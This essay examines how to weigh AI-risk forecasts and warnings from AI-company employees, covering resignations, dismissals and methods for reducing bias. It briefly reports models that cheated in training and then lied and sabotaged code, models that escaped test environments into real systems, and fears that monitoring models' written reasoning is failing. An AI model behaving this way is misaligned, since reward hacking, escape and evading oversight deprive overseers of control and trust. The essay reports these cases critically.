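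Besides the original bet on AI, Matthews cites predictions for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. He says they were very accurate, although both forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. He also cites Aschenbrenner, who projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026; $650 billion to $700 billion now seems likely. Matthews discloses that he works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety.

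He asks for little. He calls his trust a blunt heuristic, says that members of the community disagree a great deal, and still doubts some of their predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year. But he has resolved to listen to such claims, which he once would have dismissed. The record is good enough to justify that, because listening takes little effort. It would take stronger evidence to justify deference, which means adopting someone's probability without being able to check the reasons for it.

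"The community" is hard to audit as a whole because its members have disagreed with one another. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, accuses Open Philanthropy of having been badly wrong. He says that as late as 2020 it relied on a report by Cotra that put the median date for AGI 30 years away, and that it put the chance of ruin from AI below 10%. An audit of the whole community would combine Cotra's accurate forecasts for 2025 with her slow one from 2020 and with Yudkowsky's own warnings.

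A respondent who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that the funder held roughly those beliefs in 2020. But the respondent thought it looked good in hindsight, because it took seriously the chance of AGI within two decades when almost nobody else did, and spent money accordingly. The respondent also saw too little new evidence to call the 10% estimate of the risk of ruin a mistake. Events have shown that the 30-year forecast was probably too long, but they haven't shown which estimate of the danger was right.

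The same respondent observed that many people deferred to Open Philanthropy and many others to Yudkowsky, and that both groups underestimated how much they did so. In a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, GovAI researcher Ben Garfinkel had argued that Yudkowsky's record was too mixed to justify the weight people gave to his very high estimates of the risk from AI. Garfinkel's clearest examples were old predictions that nanotechnology would soon bring catastrophe and that Yudkowsky's own small team had a good chance of building advanced AI by about 2010. He also criticised Yudkowsky's later confidence that AI would advance suddenly within a single project.

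Yudkowsky had disowned the oldest of these views long before Garfinkel listed them, so they are weak evidence about how he reasons now, but a complete record would still include them. Garfinkel's list of failures is incomplete too, as a list of only Yudkowsky's successes would be. Neither list would refute Yudkowsky's argument that superhuman AI would be fatal. Garfinkel was addressing people who can't assess that argument and accept its conclusion because Yudkowsky made it.

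Another reply to Matthews, henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, grants that the worriers were right and asks what they did about it. It points out that Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano helped invent a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also turned language models into useful products. Others in the movement helped establish that models improve predictably with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. Amodei pressed OpenAI to use 10,000 of Microsoft's chips for a single model when many colleagues were sceptical, and later founded Anthropic.

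henryaj admits that all this might have happened without them. Even so, the history separates two abilities that Matthews's argument runs together. Someone can foresee that a technology will be powerful and dangerous, yet judge badly how to respond, or how they themselves will behave once they run a company that sells it. A good forecast of AI progress tests only the first ability.

### From what AI can do to what a company will do

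Progress in AI has followed fairly steady trends, so a person can forecast it well by extrapolating them and ignoring claims that they must change. Whether a company will neglect its security is harder to forecast because there is no similar trend to extrapolate. It depends on a few executives, their rivals, the law and the cost of the precautions, and the facts that matter most are often private.

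Aschenbrenner's record is the most direct evidence that skill at forecasting technology may not carry over to forecasting politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) chose and graded the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay himself, using evidence up to May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, including that electricity would limit the building of data centres and that models would improve by spending longer on each problem. The political forecasts mostly failed. No laboratories merged into a national project, Congress did not provide trillions of dollars, and chip export controls loosened when Aschenbrenner had expected them to tighten. Some of the deadlines are in 2028 or later, so the verdict on his political forecasts is provisional.

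Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner used the same method throughout, extending trends until they converged on one decisive event, and that this worked for chips and electricity but not for coalitions of people. Aschenbrenner was also optimistic that the usual methods would keep advanced AI under control, and Dubach thinks this claim has held up worst. Dubach cites experiments in which models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to lie and to sabotage code.

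In the only breakdown by topic, however, predictions about companies were more accurate than predictions about governments. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions, each with a deadline of roughly a year, and its authors grade them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. In an analysis of the forecasts made up to 2024, with half credit for partial successes, the authors scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. They conclude that they predict the technology and its builders better than they predict governments and dealmakers.

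The authors chose and graded these predictions themselves, and the samples are tiny. The industry score comes from ten forecasts, and the two scores at the bottom come from four each. Nine of those 18 forecasts were full hits, and seven of the nine were about industry. If the hits had been spread at random across the 18 forecasts, industry would have had seven or more about 8% of the time. The industry category also combines company behaviour with products and sales, so a high score may only mean that the authors could tell which products would sell. They graded just three forecasts about safety, and two were hits.

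Harris tried to judge companies' conduct in an audit of Aschenbrenner's predictions. The audit found that safety and security at the laboratories were still "roughly as inadequate as he described", and called Aschenbrenner's warnings about foreign spies vindicated. One commenter objected that China had not stolen any model by a state-sponsored attack, and another replied that evidence of such a theft might not be public yet. This kind of dispute does not arise over FrontierMath scores, but here there was no agreed test for "inadequate", so neither side could settle it.

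A good record on AI progress is some evidence that a person can also predict companies, but its strength depends on how often the two skills go together, which nobody has measured. Suppose the record raises the chance that the person is good at forecasting AI progress from 50% to 90%. If 60% of people who are good at that are also good at predicting companies, compared with 40% of everyone else, the chance that this person is good at predicting companies rises only from 50% to 58%. If the shares were 90% and 10%, it would rise to 82%. The Forecasting Research Institute's correlations don't supply the real shares, because they relate accuracy to beliefs about distant risks, not to success at predicting what companies do.

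Many warnings about developers depend partly on what AI will be able to do, and a forecaster's good record on AI progress is directly relevant to that part. For example, a warning that a company's agents will break into another firm's systems within two years can come true only if the agents are skilled enough and the company fails to contain them. A reader who puts the first at 20%, and the second at 25% given the first, gets an overall chance of 5%. If a forecaster with an excellent record convinces the reader to raise the first to 80%, the overall chance rises to 20%, even if the reader accepts none of the forecaster's views about the company.

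The 25% needs its own evidence, and predictions about companies' conduct could provide some. Two examples are Habryka's prediction about Anthropic's security thresholds and Greenblatt's about safety cases. A fair audit would collect many more, along with the reassurances from the companies' staff and defenders in the same years. Someone with no stake in any developer would grade them all by the same rule.

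## How much weight a warning from inside a company deserves

Habryka and Greenblatt were outsiders predicting what a company would do. Most people would rather hear from employees, because they can read the access logs and sit in the meetings. But an employee's warning is evidence of a problem only if it is more likely when the problem is real than when it isn't, and its weight depends on how much more likely it is.

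### How a warning changes the odds

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have a serious hidden safety problem. Before anybody speaks, the chance that any one company has the problem is 10%. An employee gives a public warning at 80 of those 100 companies. Employees at some of the other 900 give the same warning, because people can be mistaken, angry or unusually anxious.

| Share of sound companies with a warning | Warnings that are true | Warnings that are false | Chance that a given warning is true |
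|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

The calculation applies Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds after a warning are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the warning if the problem is real divided by its chance if it isn't. The odds here start at 1 to 9. A ratio of 80 to 40 doubles them to 2 to 9, or 18%, and a ratio of 80 to 5 raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%. Insiders report 80% of real problems in both rows, so knowing that employees usually speak up when something is wrong isn't enough to judge a warning.

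In a large company, one employee may well resign in public alarm even if there is no real problem. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning this way in a given year if the problem is real, but a 1 in 5,000 chance if it isn't. At least one such resignation is then only about twice as likely with the problem (95%) as without it (45%), while three or more are about 25 times as likely (58% compared with 2.3%). These figures assume that employees decide independently, so three colleagues who talked each other into leaving are closer to one warning than to three.

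### What raises or lowers the ratio

A warning is stronger evidence when the person had direct access to the facts, but only for claims about what they could see. An engineer who manages a company's passwords is well placed to report on password security, but that job gives them no special knowledge about the risk of human extinction. Specific claims also tend to be stronger evidence. Few people at a company with good security would say that 300 employees share one password, because a colleague could easily show it was false. A general feeling that the company is reckless is weaker evidence, because someone could have that feeling at almost any company.

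If employees expect to suffer for speaking up, those with mild doubts will mostly keep quiet, and the remaining warnings are likelier to come from people who are sure. Whistleblowers often do suffer. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person was fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Speaking up despite that risk is good evidence that an employee believes the warning, but the warning may still be wrong.

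A warning is weaker evidence of a problem when the employee has a grievance, because a grievance gives people at sound companies a reason to complain too. But the grievance may have come from the problem itself, if managers punished the employee for raising it. Dates help to distinguish these cases. If an engineer reported a shared password in March and lost a promotion in May, resentment about the promotion can't explain the report.

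Shares in the company normally give an employee a reason to keep quiet, so a warning from someone who still holds them deserves more weight. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported calls on X for everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. The request is reasonable, since a person who no longer needs a salary risks less by speaking, but a person's wealth doesn't affect the value of any documents they provide.

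Confidentiality terms mostly affect how much people should infer from silence. In the example with the ratio of 16, silence lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to about 2%. Suppose that legal agreements stop three quarters of all warnings, true and false alike. Any warning that still gets out raises the chance to 64%, as before, but silence lowers it only to about 8%. Agreements can also make warnings less specific, because an employee who isn't allowed to reveal the documents can offer only a general impression.

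Worried people are also more likely to leave, and many safety staff at AI developers applied for the work because they were already worried. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there by August. This high rate of departure has several possible explanations. Sam Altman's, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes from a *New Yorker* profile, was that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and he called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. Reading a warning into his departure just because he had worked on safety would be a mistake.

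Departures also affect what outsiders can learn from the staff who remain. If the most worried half of a team leaves, the other half will sound calmer than the whole team did, even if the company is no safer.

### Reports from employees in other industries

Most employee complaints never reach a newspaper. NAVEX, a firm that runs reporting hotlines for thousands of companies, publishes yearly figures on such complaints. In recent years the typical company has confirmed, at least in part, a little over 40% of the reports it investigated. That share is about half when employees give their names and about a third when they don't. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate, so some of the gap may be due to investigators not getting answers to their questions rather than to false claims.

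These figures are a poor guide to warnings about AI, because many of the reports concern harassment and other personnel matters, and the accused company usually decides whether a report is true. The 40% also can't replace the 10% in the example above, since the 10% is the chance of a problem before anyone speaks and the 40% is the chance after someone has. If the starting chance had been 10%, a confirmation rate of 40% would imply a ratio of 6, but nobody knows the starting chance.

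Claims taken outside the company face different screening. Under the American False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. The Justice Department joins about a quarter or fewer of these lawsuits. It considers the cost of a case and the strength of the proof, so its refusal to join doesn't mean it found the claim false. Still, most of these accusations fall short of what a government lawyer would take to court.

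Stubben and Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems had less legal trouble. In NAVEX's records for more than 1,000 American public companies, those with use one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. Good management may produce both the reports and the lack of lawsuits, so the result doesn't prove that reports prevent harm, but it suggests that few reports can mean employees are afraid or think nobody will act.

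An internal complaint is weak evidence against a company until we know how its managers responded. This applies to the complaints OpenAI employees sent to executives before the Hugging Face intrusion. An employee who complains internally and then goes public has usually learned something about the managers as well as the fault.

### The open letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signers, four of whom still worked there, withheld their names.

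The signers claimed that the risks of AI range from worse inequality to human extinction. Their position inside the companies added little to this general claim, which they supported mainly by pointing out that governments, experts and the companies themselves had already said the same. Their main, narrower complaint was that developers hold a great deal of private information about the risks, have only weak duties to share it, and use "broad confidentiality agreements" to stop employees from speaking.

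Outsiders could check the part about agreements, and at OpenAI the evidence was strong. Quartz reported that employees who refused to sign the company's strict terms lost their equity. Altman had acknowledged in May that OpenAI's exit papers contained a clause about cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it and promised to remove it. Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left, expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal was good evidence that he meant what he said, but the papers were much better evidence that the clause existed.

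The headline of Burga (2024), *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, went further than the letter. The signers wrote that they did not think all the companies could "be relied upon to share" what they knew, but they didn't identify any danger that either company had discovered and concealed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. Google declined to comment. The signers had asked for an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent body, and OpenAI's hotline met part of that demand. They also asked companies to stop banning criticism, to support open discussion of risks, and not to punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. These demands are specific enough to compare with each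 company's current contracts.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27 and worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He wrote that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but nearly all of that was at OpenAI. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said he had been at Anthropic for four months. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined in July and critics who say he stayed six weeks. By any of these accounts, he had little time to learn how Anthropic behaves under pressure.

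Coxon's most important statement about Anthropic got far less attention than his posts. Mills reports that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is an argument about incentives that an outsider could make equally well. It gives some support to his claim that the companies are not "acting responsibly", but it is not eyewitness testimony. He also told CBS News that AI is safe for people to use today, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*.

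Coxon was a much better witness to what his colleagues believe. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives tone this down in the press. Others at the companies could have contradicted him, but two Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", and Hubinger wrote that he was correct. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next ten years, a longer period than the one in Coxon's post.

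These confirmations show what some of the staff believe, but they are weaker evidence that the belief is right. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at the same company, and probably read the same research and talk to one another, so their agreement doesn't amount to three separate tests of the belief. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and isn't clearly on track to find one (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That statement deserves more weight, because he leads that work and would know, and because he had an obvious reason to give a more comforting answer.

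Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which he also attacked, so that criticism would usually be seen as going against his own interest.

Sceptics found signs of planning. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo replies that this is an ordinary press embargo. Signs of planning are still relevant to the ratio, because help from campaigners makes a public resignation more likely whether or not the company has a problem, but they don't affect what Hubinger and the others confirmed.

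Anthropic told CBS that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon thought the danger might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, whereas Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting training. Forlini (2026) objected in *Fortune* that Coxon had failed to say what people were supposed to do. The possible ban was at least a partial answer, and a warning can be true even if the person who gives it has no remedy.

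### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson's departure from OpenAI became public on 3 October 2026, with an essay in *The Atlantic*. He worked there for three and a half years and led work on transparency in the safety team. According to Ifeng, he also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases. He was therefore far better placed to judge how OpenAI prepares a release than Coxon was to judge Anthropic.

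Robinson concluded that, overall, OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the scale of these failures grows with the power of the systems. Readers can assess that argument without trusting him. His example, the intrusion into Hugging Face, was already public, and OpenAI has openly defended learning from releases as its way of making AI safe. Trial and error does involve errors, so the dispute is about whether the next one will be small enough to learn from.

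His position matters more for his claim, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Someone who oversaw 12 safety reports would know how long each team had for testing and whether a launch date ever cut the work short. Testing and launch dates would be stronger evidence than any description of the culture, because OpenAI could dispute them only by producing its own. He also writes that his former colleagues are smart and try to make good choices, which counts slightly in his favour because people with a grudge tend to be less generous.

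Robinson wants developers to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup prevent one mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He relies on other people's expertise here, and a nuclear safety engineer could judge the comparison better than he can.

A spokesperson for OpenAI told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. OpenAI also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this is compatible with what Robinson wrote, since a company can be improving and still not be careful enough. OpenAI gave a better reply that same week when, according to Constantin, it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests.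 That decision counts against the idea that launching always takes priority over safety, though it doesn't show that other launches weren't rushed.

### The three employees OpenAI dismissed

The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation, so treating the four departures as four signs of one problem would require further evidence.

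According to Ifeng, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures and broke its access policies. The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described what each of them had done and denied leaking a story to the news site The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

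| Employee | The employee's account | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, and tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. | His messages to METR, and the policy in force on each date |
| Balesni | He shared material for an agreement between companies, after removing sensitive details and checking with his managers. | The files he shared, and his managers' replies |
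| Wang | She accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that she had asked the IT department to remove. She reported it within minutes. | The request to IT, the access log and her report |

Much of both accounts could be true. Wang agrees that she opened the email, and Balesni agrees that he sent material outside the company. The accounts differ on whether these actions broke the rules at the time, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed people working on something else for the same actions. The best evidence on the second point would be records of how the company treated other employees who made similar mistakes, and OpenAI holds nearly all of them. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, wrote that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but that the public needed to know what kind of information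 could justify such a drastic step.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes. They were more cautious in their letter, where they wrote that conduct normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, and that this would frighten those who remained. The dismissals would have both effects whether OpenAI meant to punish criticism or was only enforcing its rules clumsily.

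A grievance over losing a job is a fair reason to discount someone's account of the dismissal, but a much weaker reason to discount their warnings about AI. The people OpenAI dismissed wrote that it is losing the ability to monitor its models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. Korbak and colleagues had started a research paper on this danger before they joined the company, so the dismissals can't have caused the belief. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares the concern, and the dismissed employees quote him calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

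The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other groups would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. So OpenAI did not stop working with METR in the weeks that followed. It is harder to tell whether the auditors have less access than they would otherwise have had, and the letter itself may have made it more awkward for OpenAI to drop them.

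### Executives who warn about their own products

Executives have the best access to information and the most obvious reasons to slant what they say. In May 2023, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the signers included leaders of three of the top AI companies. Critics have called such warnings advertising ever since. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* described them as "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction", aimed at investors, the government and business customers.

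The charge that warnings are marketing does weaken general statements. Suppose 70% of AI executives would talk about catastrophe if the danger were real, and 50% would do so if it weren't, because the talk makes their products sound powerful. The talk is then only 1.4 times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it from one executive should raise a 10% belief in the danger to about 13%. Sounding sincere doesn't change this much, because good salespeople usually sound sincere too.

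But the charge doesn't make the warning false, and it explains some warnings better than others. Gizmodo quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He can't have been promoting ChatGPT, which was still years away, although he was already a prominent investor in technology companies. The article is more persuasive about a later change of tone. After an attack on Altman's house in 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained that some of the talk about AI's dangers was irresponsible. People have reason to discount both the warnings and the complaints if a company's position on alarm changes with its interests.

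Marketing is a much weaker explanation for statements that harm the company making them. Advertisers may hint that a product is very powerful, but they don't usually announce that it broke into another company's computers. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and both paused some of their testing. These were checkable reports of failures that had consequences for the companies' work, and the public can learn more about the state of AI safety from them than from repeated remarks about extinction.

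Amodei's statements in September fall between these. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, and that "we need to slow down". The accusation partly supports Coxon's claim that executives are franker in private, though Amodei himself had been giving a 10% to 25% chance of disaster in public. He would have to specify who lied, when, and what they knew at the time for anyone to check it. The call to slow down could hurt Anthropic's business, or do little harm if rivals slowed down too and Anthropic kept its place. Readers can find out which by watching whether Anthropic delays anything it would otherwise have sold.

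Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the leading laboratories "lousy messengers" on safety but thought it would be foolish to ignore them. Reassurances from executives deserve the same skepticism. A chief executive with shares to sell would probably call the company's safeguards strong whether they were or not, so Anthropic's statement to CBS about its safeguards is hardly evidence of their strength. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence is much stronger evidence, because very few companies would want an employee to write it if it were untrue.

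## Keeping loyalty out of the judgment

Readers have good reason to discount what executives say about their own products, but readers have attachments too. Someone who uses Claude every day, or who has admired Yudkowsky for years, can understand calibration and hindsight and still judge one side more leniently.

*Epistemic Spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such attachments affect how people read a track record. Participants had a financial reason to sort coloured shapes correctly into two kinds. Beforehand, they saw shape-sorting answers and political opinions that they believed came from several other people. Some of these people were usually right and some were only guessing. Participants came to believe that those who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes, and preferred their advice even when others had been more accurate.

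The participants had the records in front of them, so the problem was not a lack of information. People who fear AI and people who think the fears are silly may likewise remember forecasts from their own side as better than they were. Most people probably feel less strongly about a software company than about politics, though perhaps not those who have built a career on praising or attacking such a company.

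Working for one side also changes the judgment of trained professionals. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All of them read the same files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap reached 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the experts' earlier sympathies can't explain the gap. Money may not be the only cause, because each expert also met a lawyer from the side they thought had hired them. An assessor who shares an office with a developer's staff is exposed to the same kind of influence.

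### Swapping the names

The easiest way to check a verdict for loyalty is to imagine the same facts with a different name attached and ask whether the verdict would stand.

A reader who forgives Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause, because the company announced the change openly and explained why, should ask whether they would have forgiven OpenAI or Meta after the same announcement. The same test applies to critics. A reader who gives Yudkowsky credit for predictions that a friend remembers hearing at a gathering should be willing to give Sam Altman credit on the word of one of Altman's friends.

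The name attached to a proposal can strongly affect how people judge it. In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) asked American students to judge a welfare policy. Liberal students supported a harsh policy if they read that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they read that Republicans did. The students denied that the party had influenced them, so a reader's confidence in being impartial is weak evidence of impartiality.

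*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) provides the best evidence that an imagined swap helps. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with conflicting results. People usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing and come away with stronger views. Telling participants to be as objective as possible made no difference. Telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result largely removed the bias. The experiment swapped results rather than names, but the mental step is much the same.

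Swapping the names has a weakness, because companies differ in more than name. If one developer has broken three promises and another has broken none, a reader can reasonably be more suspicious of the first when both break one this year. The swap therefore has to include the relevant history, but a loyal reader can always find some difference to call relevant. It helps to write down the difference and ask whether it would have counted if it had favored the other company. An editor could do better by giving two groups of readers the same account, with the names swapped for one group, and comparing their verdicts. That would measure the bias without relying on readers to be honest about their own.

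### Hiding who is involved

Medical researchers often hide from the assessor which patients received the treatment. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis (Noseworthy et al., 1994), some neurologists knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. The neurologists who knew saw a benefit from one of the treatments after 6, 12 and 24 months, but those who examined the same patients without knowing saw none.

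*Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) collected 21 trials that used both assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received and assessors who didn't. On average, those who knew exaggerated the benefit by 36%, measured as a ratio of odds, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 57%. In a typical trial, a different verdict on only 3% of the patients was enough to produce the exaggeration, so assessors can be honest about nearly every case and still bias the overall result.

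A larger study seems to conflict with this. In 2020 Moustgaard and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 reviews of medical treatments and found no average difference in the results. But they compared different trials, which differ in many other ways, whereas Hróbjartsson's team compared two assessors within the same trial. That makes Hróbjartsson's study better evidence about how a lack of blinding affects an assessor. The 2020 result is still a reason not to assume that every unblinded verdict is badly wrong.

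Hiding the names of institutions also has an effect. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared reviewers at a computer science conference who could see who had written each paper with reviewers who could not. The odds of recommending a paper from a top company were about twice as high among reviewers who could see the names.

To keep loyalty out of the judgment, an editor would replace "Anthropic" with "Company A" and the warner's name with a letter before giving the file to assessors. The editor can do this with or without hiding the outcome. Assessors may still recognise the company, because there are only about nine leading developers and their documents are full of recognisable terms. Anybody who follows the subject will know which company has AI Safety Levels. The editor can ask assessors to guess the company, then check whether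 those who guessed correctly were kinder or harsher than the rest. If nearly everyone guesses correctly, the editor should report that the blinding failed.

### Criteria first, then an outside panel

People who favour one side often unknowingly choose standards that suit it. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. Participants acknowledged the woman's strengths but decided that the job needed whichever strength the man had. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to the criteria before learning which candidate was the man.

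"Safe" is as flexible a word as "qualified". A defender of Anthropic can decide that "safe" means publishing a lot of safety research, and a critic can decide that it means keeping promises. Each will then find that the facts support their view. If they had agreed on a definition before looking at any company, at least one of them would probably have had to accept an unwelcome result. Similarly, in Murrie's experiment, the side that hired the forensic experts had less effect on their scores on the risk scale that left less to their discretion.

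Criteria set in advance can be flawed, as with the Manifold question that would have counted a one-day pause in training. But once people have seen the results, even a sensible correction looks like cheating. The best solution is probably to publish the verdict under the original rule, then the verdict under the corrected rule, with the reason for the change.

Some cases will remain unclear under any rule. An outside panel can decide those, as Habryka and Hubinger arranged in case they disagreed about their question on Anthropic's commitments. In commercial arbitration, each side often strikes unacceptable names from a list of arbitrators, and whoever is left decides the dispute. The list would be short for disputes about AI developers, because people who understand the evidence have often worked for a developer, taken its funding or shared a house with its staff, while people without such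 ties may need months to learn the subject. A panel with one known supporter, one known critic and a chair acceptable to both may be more realistic than one made up of people with no opinions.

### Questions that opponents choose together

If each side picks its own questions, it will pick ones it expects to support its view. Opponents can instead look for questions on which they expect different answers, and agree in advance what each answer would mean.

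Suppose a critic of a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will postpone a major release for safety reasons next year, and a defender thinks there is a 70% chance. If the company does postpone one, the result favours the defender's view by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the critic's view by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. This is a good question because either view could lose support. If both people would answer 50%, the result can't help us choose between their views, however important the question sounds.

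*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. After long discussions, the typical member of the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%. The two sides also looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds. One of the most useful was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar group would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet learning the answer to even the best of these questions would have closed only a small part of the gap.

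The project found that the two groups did not disagree mainly because they had never heard each other's arguments, or because they expected very different things from the next few years. They differed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Their disagreement about this century's risk was therefore partly about how soon such an outcome might come.

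The method needs opponents who are willing to work together, and the angriest ones usually aren't. It also can't correct an error that both sides share. And the question about METR is useful only if both sides trust METR's independence, because neither would learn much from a finding it suspected the companies of influencing.

### Who pays and appoints the assessor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that checked their pollution. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Among the half that kept the usual system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

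For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. A second team repeated some of the measurements without telling the auditor which.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the second team's.

These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

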